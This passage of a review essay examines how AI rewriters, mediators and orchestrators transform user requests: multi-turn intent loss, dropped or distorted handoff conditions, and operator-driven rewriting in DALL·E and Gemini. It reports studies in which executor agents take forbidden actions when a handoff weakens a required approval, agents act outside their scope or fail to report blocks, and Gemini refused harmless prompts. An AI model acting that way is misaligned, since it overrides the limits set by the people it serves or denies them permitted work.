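The mediator follows rules that another model, the refiner, writes in advance. People who get a bad answer often rephrase until they get a good one, which leaves a failed conversation and a successful request for the same task. The refiner compares the two and works out what a reader of the failed conversation should have picked up. Liu and colleagues didn't have real histories of this kind, so they built pairs from tasks that a model had failed when given the instruction in pieces but solved when given it in full. They used five examples for each type of task.

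Under one resulting rule, the mediator must collect all the numbers and relationships "provided exclusively by the user" and ignore the assistant's replies. Under another, it must treat the previous solution as unsatisfactory unless the user has explicitly approved it. The mediator then writes the request in the first person, as if it were the user.

The table gives average scores over four kinds of task: programming, database queries, calls to software tools, and maths.

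| Model | Full request | Request in pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered between 55 and 62 percent of the loss. (GPT-5.2's four scores for the full request actually average 91.1, but using that figure barely changes the result.) Simpler ways of managing the conversation helped much less. With GPT-4o-mini, summarizing the conversation raised the score from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts about the user, raised it to 56.5.

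### What a mediator can't recover

Liu and colleagues argue that models get lost because users leave out information. They say a model then guesses what an average user would want, and a larger model only gets better at that guess. This may well be true of many real conversations, but their experiment doesn't test it. They used Laban and colleagues' tasks, which split an instruction into pieces that together contain everything in the original. The mediator therefore had to find and arrange facts that the user had already stated or would state before the end of the conversation.

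The mediator can't recover facts that nobody stated. Its request can't contain more information about the user's intent than the conversation and the mediator's rules do. If the user never mentions that snowballs melt, the mediator can write a request that looks clear and complete, and the answer will still be three hours, with no allowance for melting. A long history with one person might reveal that they always want code in Python, but it won't reveal how fast today's snowballs are melting. The mediator then has to leave the detail open, guess, or have the system ask the user.

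Even for facts that the user did state, it isn't clear that the mediator is the best method. On the same four kinds of task, Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 when it received all the pieces in one list, close to its 86.8 with the original instruction and well above the 73.9 with the mediator. The comparison somewhat favors the list, which used the prepared text of the pieces instead of the simulated user's wording and can be compiled only once the user is known to have finished. Liu and colleagues also put the pieces in a more natural order. Still, a ten-point gap suggests that the mediator lost or distorted some of what the user had said.

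Repeating the user's messages at the end of the conversation, with the assistant's earlier replies still in place, gave only 66.5. Repeating them at every turn, which doesn't require knowing when the user has finished, gave 61.8. Much of the benefit of a fresh start therefore probably comes from removing the assistant's wrong guesses. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this, finding that in ongoing conversations models often responded about as well when a placeholder replaced all their earlier replies.

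That shortcut fails when the user says something like "make the second option cheaper", because the option exists only in the assistant's reply. A mediator that reads the whole transcript can work out what "the second option" means, which is a good reason to have one. But tasks made by cutting up self-contained instructions rarely test this ability. *SeDT* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, points out that the mediator also needs past interactions from the same type of task and two or three extra model calls per request.

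Another design replaces the conversation with a numbered list of everything the user wants. The prompt in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) requires the rewriter to derive the list from the user's messages, keep every sub-task separate, and not suggest asking for clarification. These are sensible precautions against dropped conditions. But the assistant receives only the list, and a rewriter that can't suggest a question has no good way to handle a detail the user never gave.

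### When the user changes the request

Collecting everything the user said works only if all of it still applies. If someone asks for a hotel in Rome and later changes it to Naples, the combined list contains both cities, and either city would pass a check for unsupported additions.

*When Users Change Their Minds* measures this problem with a benchmark called IntentFlux. Each request is a set of requirements, and a simulated user adds, deletes or replaces items. Some outdated items are values that the user later replaces, such as Rome. Others, called decoys, are extra requirements that the user later withdraws. The benchmark includes a decoy only if following it would change the model's grade. At the end, the simulated user asks for the final answer without restating the request.

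All eight models in the main comparison did much worse after the dialogues than when they received the final request directly. GPT-5.4 fully solved 61 percent of tasks from the direct request and 22 percent after the dialogues with the most changes. The smallest drop for any model was 34 percentage points.

Dialogues with more changes are also longer, so the researchers ran a control with one model, Qwen3.5-122B. The user stated the final request in the first message, then confirmed over the same number of turns that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the dialogues with changes. Length alone therefore explains little of the drop in score. But the control also removed the need to put the request together from several messages, so the remaining loss isn't all due to outdated requirements.

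The paper's remedy, StateForge, adds a second model that keeps a list of current requirements. After each user message, this tracker removes anything the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. For example, if a user moves a trip from March to August, the tracker should also discard the flight the assistant had picked for March. StateForge inserts the updated list just before the user's latest message and leaves the full conversation in place.

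StateForge, which tracks and restates the user's current request, raised Qwen's average score from 0.367 to 0.467 on a fixed set of 125 tasks. However, the evidence that the tracker itself is responsible is weak. In a separate run, StateForge scored 0.428, while two plain recaps of the conversation that used as many model calls and as much text scored 0.403 and 0.441. These scores are too close to tell apart. Restating the current request seems to help, but StateForge's more elaborate way of maintaining it hasn't yet proved better than a recap.

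Giving the model the correct final list, instead of the tracker's estimate, raised the score to 0.549 in the main comparison, still far below the 0.778 for a single message. Tack and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.5 on database queries. The model scored 65 percent after the user switched between related tasks. Restating the true request at every turn raised this to 75 percent, but the model scored 80 percent when it got the request on its own.

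These results count against the assumption in Liu and colleagues' formula that the conversation affects the response only through the inferred intent. If that were true, supplying the correct intent should have closed the gap. Something in the old conversation evidently still interferes. A mediator that passes on only its rewritten request avoids this interference, but then the assistant can't use the conversation to notice a mistake in the rewrite. Which risk is greater depends on how accurately the rewriter can capture what the user meant.

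After each turn of the maths conversations, Tack and colleagues tested that ability separately by asking GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98 percent of the time when the user had added two details and 96 percent when they had revised two, but only 82 percent after two switches to a related task. A rewriter is therefore probably safer when a user corrects a value than when they move to a new task that reuses some details of the old one.

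### Rejected ideas that return

A user can also suggest a change and then decide against it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this by inserting different exchanges into otherwise identical tasks. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, which costs $300. The user then proposes changing the order to two bags. If the user accepts the change, the answer becomes $150, and if they reject it, the answer is still $300. In a neutral version, the user only asks two questions about how the number of bags enters the calculation.

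| How eight models received the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole request in one message | 91.7% |
| In pieces | 55.4% |
| In pieces, with two neutral questions | 51.0% |
| In pieces, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| In pieces, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

A rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, even though the request was unchanged. More than half of that drop also appeared after the neutral questions, so some of it comes from the interruption rather than the rejected idea. Repeated rejections were more clearly harmful. In a test with four models, four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four rounds of neutral questions.

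The large drop in scores from splitting up the request calls for some caution. On database queries, five of the eight models scored between 42 and 43 percent when the request came in pieces, although they differ greatly in ability. That suggests a limit somewhere in the test itself. Such a limit would affect comparisons between the different exchanges less, since they use the same tasks and scoring.

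Chen and colleagues then looked at tasks that models solved without the inserted exchange but failed with it. After a rejection, 60 percent of the wrong answers contained the rejected value, and after an accepted change, 31 percent contained the old value. For example, a user suggested raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then said the revision didn't work. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and got $8 instead of $6. The percentages may overstate how often models made this mistake, because the check covered explanations and code comments as well as the final result, so it would also count a response that mentioned the rejected value only to set it aside.

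A rewriter could help here by passing on only what the user decided. When the researchers put the whole task in one message, accuracy was 84.2 percent with a rejected proposal added at the end and 91.7 percent without it. So a faithful rewrite of the onion task should specify four bags and leave out the discussion of two, but keep any exclusion the user still wants.

### Finding the misreading

Rewriters and trackers sometimes record something wrongly, and the mistake may not show until several turns later, when the user rejects an answer. Starting again discards everything the system got right. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a method, Loci, that estimates which earlier interpretation caused the failure.

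Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.". Every flight it offers will be wrong, but a rejection doesn't reveal which of the recorded conditions is to blame. Loci considers all the flights the user could still want and gives each one a probability, *b*(*x*), which is higher for flights that fit more of the recorded conditions. The probability that condition *i* is wrong is then

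*cᵢ* = Σ *b*(*x*) [1 − *ℓᵢ*(*x*)], summed over all candidates *x*

where *ℓᵢ*(*x*) is 1 if flight *x* satisfies the condition as recorded and 0 if it doesn't. The formula adds up the probability of every flight that the condition rules out. If evening flights match everything else the user said and together have a probability of 0.7, the condition "before 6 p.m." gets a score of at least 0.7.

Loci keeps the recorded conditions if the highest score is low, asks the user to confirm the suspect condition if the score is in the middle, and deletes the condition if the score is high. Morosini and colleagues tested this on games of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B guessed wrong because of its own misunderstandings. Loci needed about 8 further exchanges on average to reach the right answer, while starting over took 42. Depending on the subject of the game, Loci needed 46 to 79 percent fewer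 exchanges than the best competing method.

Asking Llama to find its own mistakes worked less well. When the system checked every suspect condition with the user, it needed 41 percent fewer further exchanges if Loci chose the suspects than if Llama did. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and a stronger one might be better at finding its own mistakes. But the misunderstanding that caused an error can also make the error hard to see, which is a reason to keep the checking separate from the model that interpreted the request.

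Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, which is easy to make for flights and much harder for an essay or a computer program. It also assumes the user's goal stays the same. If someone rejects an evening flight because they have just decided to travel in the morning, Loci will look for a misreading in conditions the assistant recorded correctly.

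## What is lost when one AI agent hands a request to another?

An orchestrator often writes several requests, each covering part of the user's task, whereas a mediator in a chatbot writes one request for one model. The executors that receive the orchestrator's requests may run searches, write code or change files before the user sees anything.

In a typical delegation, the orchestrator reads the user's request *q* and its context *c*, and decides how to divide the work. For each part it writes a self-contained instruction, *q′*, since the executor normally can't see the earlier conversation. The executor carries out *q′* and returns a final answer, and the orchestrator combines the answers into a reply. The orchestrator never sees the searches the executor ran or the pages it read. Keeping these out of the orchestrator's input is much of the reason to delegate, since models cost more to run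 and often become less accurate as their input gets longer.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also has an alternative called a fork, which inherits the whole context, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In ordinary delegation, neither agent can easily notice if *q′* asks for the wrong thing. The executor has never seen *q*, so it has nothing to compare *q′* with. The orchestrator has seen both, but it wrote *q′* from its own reading of *q*, and an answer that fits this reading gives it no reason to recheck *q*. A bare answer such as "2015" doesn't show whether the executor looked up the right thing.

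### One agent against an orchestrator

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegation helps with finding facts on the web. The questions came from four datasets, and each asked for several independent facts: the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, the growth rates of four economies, or the launch years of four products. Each dataset had one set of questions about facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends, and another about later facts.

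The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Each worked in four arrangements. With no tools, it answered from memory. As a single agent, it could search the web. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator that couldn't search had to send every item to an executor that could. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer items from memory. The same model served as both orchestrator and executor. The table gives the average share of items the models got right.

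| Arrangement | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forcing the orchestrator to delegate made no difference on average when the models might already know the answer, but it lowered scores by about nine percentage points for newer facts. Across all 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse than a single agent in 21, better in 10 and the same in one.

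A shortage of searches doesn't explain the loss. For a question about five books, the single agent could run ten searches, while the orchestrator could call an executor ten times with two searches per call, for a total of twenty. However, the single agent had the advantage that it could spend most of its searches on one difficult book. The system prompts also differed slightly, since only the executor's included an instruction to use its tools "judiciously", which may have discouraged some searches.

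Individual models differed widely from the average. GPT-5 fell from 0.89 alone to 0.35 under forced delegation on recent growth rates, and from 0.91 to 0.60 on new books. Those two results account for about five of the nine points in the table. Qwen did better under forced delegation than alone in six of eight conditions, and gained 25 points on new products. The study shows that a capable model can lose a lot of accuracy by working through a copy of itself, but not that delegation is harmful in general.

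### The novel that became a song

The book questions listed titles without saying they were books. When an orchestrator sent a single title to an executor, it often guessed the missing details and added them, much as a rewriter adds terms to an ordinary search query. Stojanovska and colleagues had an LLM judge compare the first instruction about each book with the user's question and flag anything that narrowed or changed which work was meant.

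Under forced delegation, GPT-5 specified the medium (novel, film, song and so on) for up to 98 percent of the older books, and 93 percent of these additions were correct. For the new books, only 6 percent of its additions were correct under forced delegation and 4 percent under optional delegation. The other models' additions were also much less reliable for the new books.

One of the new books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its executor to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The executor followed this instruction correctly and answered 2015, which is the song's release year but the wrong answer to the user's question. Checking a second source would not have caught the error, because it would have confirmed the song's date.

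This is narrowing, because the title alone could mean the song or the novel and the orchestrator chose one. The other four titles on the user's list were all books, which was a clue that the orchestrator had and the executor didn't. The clue may have been weak, since GPT-5 might not have recognized the other new titles either. Still, the orchestrator removed evidence of what the user meant by splitting the list, and then added a detail that pointed to the song. If the executor had received only the title, it could at least have found both works.

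With another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club* by Kathryn Stockett, the executor had a chance to notice the mistake. GPT-5 asked for the year of "the most notable film or short film" with that exact title. The executor's searches found the novel three times, but it had been asked for a film, so it guessed 1913. The orchestrator put 1913 in its final answer.

A single agent adds wrong details too, though less often. When Claude added a medium, such as "film", to its own first search for a new book, the medium was wrong every time, yet Claude got 90 percent of the new books right. That may be because it rarely added one. But an agent that searches for a film and finds a novel still has the user's question and can correct its mistake.

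Stojanovska and colleagues didn't measure how many wrong answers came from altered instructions, and some clearly had other causes. In one case, an orchestrator told an executor to get growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The executor didn't report the block, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. On items where a website refused access, single agents got about 73 percent right, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation. Orchestrators also sometimes rejected correct answers. One executor correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator concluded that the "Subagent is wrong" and that the year was 2022.

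### Would a rule against assumptions help?

Additions can also help, so forbidding the orchestrator from adding anything the user didn't say would remove useful details too. When the user asked about *Sebring*, a 2016 book whose title is also the name of a city in Florida, an orchestrator added the author, Kristen Ashley, and this helped the executor find the right work. When the models were forced to delegate, the authors that GPT-5 added for older books were correct 95 percent of the time, and those that Claude added were always correct.

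Stojanovska and colleagues therefore doubt that a simple rule would be enough. A rule against assumptions would remove knowledge that misleads an executor about unfamiliar titles, but the same knowledge identifies familiar ones. They didn't test such a rule, so it could still do more good than harm on new material. A narrower rule might allow additions only for works the model recognizes. GPT-5 already seemed to make this distinction when naming authors, which it did much less often for new books, but it still specified the medium.

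The two prompt changes that were tested addressed other problems. One told agents not to repeat a search in different words. Repeats fell from 19.4 to 17.7 percent of consecutive searches for Qwen but rose from 4.4 to 6.6 percent for GPT-5. The other told executors to report pages they couldn't open. Under forced delegation, this raised GPT-5's score on growth rates from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the 0.89 it scored alone. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 0.73 to 0.64.

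All four models date from 2025, and newer ones exist. A model with a later cutoff will recognize *The Night We Met* but not next year's novels. This study doesn't show whether newer models guess less when they don't recognize something.

### Details that don't get passed on

There is some evidence from newer models about the opposite mistake, leaving something out. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built AI agents for business tasks such as checking contracts against company policy. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated client and then told a coding subagent what to write. The orchestrator was told in its instructions that attached files would arrive in a field called "file_data", and the finished program had to look there.

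In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had this field name but never passed it on. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to the coder that "The document text is whatever is in the input". The coder guessed three other field names, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review. Most of the 29 builds were for this contract-checking task, where they averaged 0.18 and the other builds averaged 0.44.

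Stronger models made this mistake less often. Each model did 18 builds that involved attachments. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it four times, and gpt-oss-120b lost it eight times. But Srivastava and colleagues chose a field name because it is easy to find in code. They note that orchestrators can also fail to pass on business rules or the client's answers, which is much harder to measure. The strongest models may still be losing some of that information.

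A handoff can also mention a requirement but no longer treat it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a request to send a vendor summary outside the company and finds that the summary can't go out yet because the security team hasn't approved sending it. The handoff to the next agent mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway. A check for dropped conditions that only looked for the word "approval" would miss this error.

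Sun and colleagues compared several ways of writing the handoff. The executor never took a forbidden action when the handoff stated the obstacle directly, but took one in 60.8 percent of cases when the handoff left the obstacle for someone else to deal with. They also tested repairs to weakened handoffs. Adding only a mention of the missing approval reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 to 73.4 percent, while adding an explicit label that the action must stop reduced them to zero. The handoff therefore has to state both the condition and what it forbids.

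These figures don't show how often real orchestrators weaken a requirement, because the researchers chose the kinds of handoff to test. They also set up the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone. When they instead told the executor to check for authorization first, it took a forbidden action in only 1.6 percent of cases, even though the handoffs were as weak as before. A system can therefore behave well in testing while its agents still pass on distorted requirements, which could cause trouble if someone later swaps in a less careful executor.

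### What users notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied delegation from the user's side in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used samples of them to build a taxonomy of 23 types of failure in how an agent carries out a task. A language model then applied the taxonomy to the whole collection and found 6,623 complaints that fitted it.

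Several types involve an agent changing or exceeding what the user asked for:

| Type of failure | What the agent does | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the agreed or expected course of work | 11.5% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Acts outside the task | 7.5% |
| Role boundary violation | Exceeds its role, for example by editing when asked for advice | 0.8% |
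| Unsanctioned delegation | Starts unnecessary subagents or gives them too much power | 0.6% |

Together these make up about a third of the complaints. People post about what annoys them, so this figure doesn't measure the share of tasks that go wrong. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users complained about a type of failure and how many survey participants had experienced it.

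The survey's participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 types of failure, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. Participants considered unsanctioned delegation both serious and hard to spot. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the ratings for any single type are uncertain.

Users mostly see one agent, even when several are working. Someone who complains that an agent ignored an instruction usually can't tell whether the executor disobeyed it or never received it. The taxonomy describes what users experienced, so it doesn't distinguish these causes either, although they need different fixes.

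### What developers have learned about writing instructions

Developers who can read the messages between agents have found both problems. The best-known study is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), the study collected more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The types that *LumiMAS* (2025) describes include agents drifting from the intended goal, withholding critical information, and disregarding what another agent has contributed.

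The AppSci-Bench results suggest that better models fix some of this. But Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), concluded that better models alone won't fix all of it, because a badly organized group of capable agents can still fail.

A later study, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), supports the more pessimistic view. It analyzed more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent had its own private information, and some represented people with conflicting interests. One of the 20 failures it describes is "scope distortion", in which a limit such as a price ceiling or an approval requirement is dropped, narrowed or broadened when one agent delegates a task to another. It doesn't report how often this happened.

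In one customer-service run, a coordinator learned that the legal team had approved a discount subject to conditions, including a 7 percent cap on price rises at renewal. The coordinator never passed the record to the agent responsible for the customer database, and the final entry failed the check for those terms. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. If that holds more widely, an orchestrator that receives "2015" is unlikely to look up the song and find the mistake.

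When Anthropic built the research feature of its Claude chatbot, the lead agent at first gave subagents vague instructions, some as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and they duplicated each other's work or left gaps, according to ZenML's *Building a multi agent research system for complex information tasks*. Anthropic then had the lead agent specify an objective, an output format, which tools to use and where the task ended. The system beat a single agent by 90.2 percent in the company's own evaluation. This gain is compatible with the losses Stojanovska and colleagues found, because five release years fit easily into one agent's context, while a broad research project may not.

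Teaching slides from UT Austin illustrate the same advice. They contrast "Research subagents and tell me what matters" with an instruction to find the measured costs of agent teams in official Anthropic sources, return at most five claims with supporting passages, and stop after three sources. The longer version is much easier to carry out, but it rules out independent measurements of those costs. If the user hadn't asked for official sources only, the executor couldn't tell that the orchestrator had added the restriction.

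Specific instructions can therefore prevent duplicated work without being faithful to the user. GPT-5's request for the year of Lord Huron's song was specific and self-contained, and it followed most of the advice developers give. An orchestrator can reasonably decide how to divide the work, what format to ask for and when an executor should stop, but details about what the user is looking for must come from the user's request or its context.

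## What happens when the rewriter also serves the operator's aims?

The orchestrator that sent its executor to look for a song instead of a novel guessed wrong, without any instruction to prefer songs. But sometimes a rewriter departs from a request because the operator, the company that runs the service, has given it another aim as well. It may have been told to keep out forbidden content, vary the people shown in pictures, protect privacy, save money or keep users watching.

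A test prompt in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) asks for a picture of Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii. The rewriter that prepares prompts for DALL·E 3, an image generator, replaces his name with "a political leader". It has to recognize the name to replace it, so a rewriter with a better grasp of language would make the change more reliably.

Suppose *F*(*q′*) measures how well a rewrite fits the user's request and context, and *G*(*q′*) measures how well it serves the operator's other aim. A rewriter with both aims in effect looks for the *q′* that maximizes

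*F*(*q′*) + *λ* *G*(*q′*)

where *λ* is the weight on the operator's aim. A misreading is a mistake in estimating *F*, and more capable models should make fewer of those, but they leave *λ* where it was. If the two terms favor different rewrites and *λ* is large enough, even a rewriter that understands the user perfectly will choose something the user wouldn't. It will also tend to err in the same direction each time.

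Most rewriters follow written instructions and never compute such a sum, but Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, set the weight explicitly. They trained an agent to decide, sentence by sentence, whether a medical question should go to a strong remote model or stay with a weaker local one. Its reward was

*R* = TaskGain − *λ* × PrivacyLeak²

TaskGain is 1 if a judge finds the final answer at least as good as a reference answer to the full question, and 0 otherwise. PrivacyLeak is the share of personal details that reach the remote model. Raising *λ*, the weight on privacy, from 1 to 20 cut the average leak from 15.5 to 1.2 percent, but the share of answers that met the judge's standard fell from 90.1 to 79.2 percent. The agent routed sentences instead of rewriting them. The language models stayed the same throughout, so the drop in answer quality came from the greater weight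 on privacy, not worse understanding.

### The signs in DALL·E 2

OpenAI began a limited release of DALL·E 2, the predecessor of DALL·E 3, in April 2022. The company had filtered the training data for safety, and it acknowledges in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* that the filtering created or amplified bias towards certain demographics.

That July, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI announced a technique to make pictures of people reflect the world's population more accurately. OpenAI said it applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't mention adding words to users' prompts in the announcement.

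Users discovered the added words by entering unfinished sentences. Offert and Phan (2022) recount in *A Sign That Spells* that, on the day of the announcement, Andy Baio entered the prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words like "woman", "black" and "Asian". Because the prompt stopped where the sign's text should begin, any words the system added at the end became that text. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says" and got a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to the magazine that the company modified "underspecified" prompts, adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

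The added words are easier to defend than the secrecy. A picture of a firefighter has to show a particular person, just as the raccoon's formal clothes had to be particular clothes, and if the prompt is sent unchanged, the model's training data determines who appears. Adding "female" to some of these prompts stays within what the users asked for. But a random choice can still be wrong for a user with a particular picture in mind, and the sign prompts show that the added words could change the content of a picture as well as the person in it.

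Offert and Phan object that OpenAI changed users' prompts instead of fixing the model. Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher, made a similar point in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, calling the change a "band-aid" but granting that the results were less biased than before. The secrecy also hindered outside research, because anyone who tested DALL·E 2 for bias after July 2022 was testing the model and the hidden words together, perhaps without knowing it.

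### What the DALL·E 3 rewriter removes

By October 2023 OpenAI was documenting this practice in ChatGPT, where GPT-4 wrote the prompts that went to DALL·E 3. According to the system card, the rewriting was meant to fill in details to make a more compelling picture, remove the names of public figures, give people specific attributes, and describe branded objects generically. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriter to describe a wider range of people.

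The Decoder's *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder* prints some of the rewriter's instructions. When it replaces a name, it must avoid titles that could give the person away, so a president becomes a "politician" and the Pope a "religious figure". If the user names an artist, the rewriter must describe the style without referring to anyone, or delete the reference if it doesn't know the artist. Under the definitions used here, these changes deliberately drop conditions, since the rewriter must use wording that keeps the downstream model from working out whom the user meant.

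Replacing names didn't always work, because an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom the final prompt hadn't named. OpenAI illustrates this with the Kim Jong-un prompt and another that asked for the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby. The rewriter had changed James's name to "a professional basketball player". OpenAI responded with refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a filter on finished pictures.

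OpenAI conceded that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt", may introduce biases of its own and may not match an individual user's preferences. In one of its examples, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings in a palace, placing them among the potato citizens. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed both the man and the blurred scenery behind him.

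The potato kings and the missing dictator are different kinds of failure. OpenAI wanted varied people in pictures of people, and the rewriter applied that aim to a picture of vegetables. A rewriter that understood requests better could avoid this mistake, but it would still remove Kim Jong-un's name, because OpenAI intended that.

In its own tests, OpenAI scored rewritten prompts on how closely they matched the company's "idealized behavior" for depicting people. Tuned instructions alone scored 64.0, and a second rewrite by GPT-4 raised this to 75.3. The higher score means closer agreement with OpenAI's guidelines, but not necessarily with the user. OpenAI launched without the second rewrite, partly because it would have slowed the service down, so speed was a competing aim too.

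### Gemini's soldiers and Vikings

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people, then switched it off within three weeks. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

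Raghavan defended the aim itself, because someone who asks for football players may well want a variety of people. But a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. On this account, the soldiers, much like the potato kings, came from applying a good default to a request that had already ruled it out.

People often cite Gemini as a case of prompt rewriting, but Raghavan doesn't mention rewriting in his post, and the "tuning" he describes could be training, hidden instructions or both. The episode is therefore weak evidence about rewriters in particular, though it is good evidence about what happens when an operator's aim overrides a request.

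Image services, including the OpenAI and Google Cloud tools behind the otter and raccoon examples, still rewrite prompts. According to Microsoft's documentation from late 2025, its Azure cloud service rewrites every DALL·E 3 request by default and steers the new prompt away from public figures, certain copyrighted characters, and sexual, hateful or violent content. Even where a developer can read the revised text, it doesn't show which changes were meant to improve the picture and which to enforce a policy.

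### Hiding personal details from a stronger model

Privacy is probably the easiest of the operator's aims to defend, because it usually protects the user. People mention names, illnesses and money troubles in their requests, and the most capable models mostly run on somebody else's computers.

Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, proposed a compromise called privacy-conscious delegation. A small model on the user's own machine, or on a server the user trusts, rewrites the request *q* as a less revealing prompt *q′*. A stronger remote model answers *q′*. The local model then combines that answer with *q*, which never left the machine, and writes the final response. If *q* contains *n* private details, the leakage is the share that survives in the rewrite:

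Leak = (number of private details in *q′*) / *n*

They tested this on 237 real requests, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one. They measured quality as the share of responses that an LLM judge rated at least as good as the chatbot's original answer.

| Method | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model, full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| Remote model, private details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
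| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |

PAPILLON clearly beats blanking out details. It beats the local model alone by just four points, or about nine requests, and the judge is too imprecise for such a small difference to be reliable. When the judge rated a response as good enough, a majority of human raters agreed only 65 percent of the time.

Delegation works well when the private details can be filled in afterwards, but badly when the task depends on them. One user wanted a cold-call script for a named person at a named courier company. The rewriter asked for a generic script, and the local model put the names back. Another user wanted to reword an email telling a colleague, Sandy, that Uber was the cheapest and quickest way to collect some equipment. The rewriter instead asked the remote model for good ways to ship sensitive electronics. The final email told Sandy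 to use a carrier such as FedEx or UPS, the opposite of what the user had written. It scored 0 for quality and 0 for leakage, where 0 is the best possible leakage score.

### Which details does the task need?

Later systems try to keep a private detail when the task depends on it. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, give the example of a peanut allergy, which matters to a request for hiking snacks but not to a request for a program that renames files. They labeled the details in each training request as essential or as sensitive but unnecessary, then trained a small rewriter with the reward

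*R* = −1 if any unnecessary detail leaks, and otherwise *ρ*^*α* × *L*

Here *ρ* is the share of essential details that survive, *α* is a constant between 0 and 1 that gives extra credit for the first few, and *L* is a discount for long rewrites.

The table shows how well Llama 3.1 8B, with help from GPT-4o, answered multiple-choice medical questions to which the researchers had added irrelevant personal details. PUFT is an earlier method that also tries to keep only what the task needs.

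| Method | Correct answers | Rewrites that leaked an unnecessary detail |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 60.7% | none |
| PAPILLON | 49.2% | 46.7% |
| PUFT | 62.8% | 28.5% |
| Huang and colleagues' rewriter | 66.7% | 4.2% |

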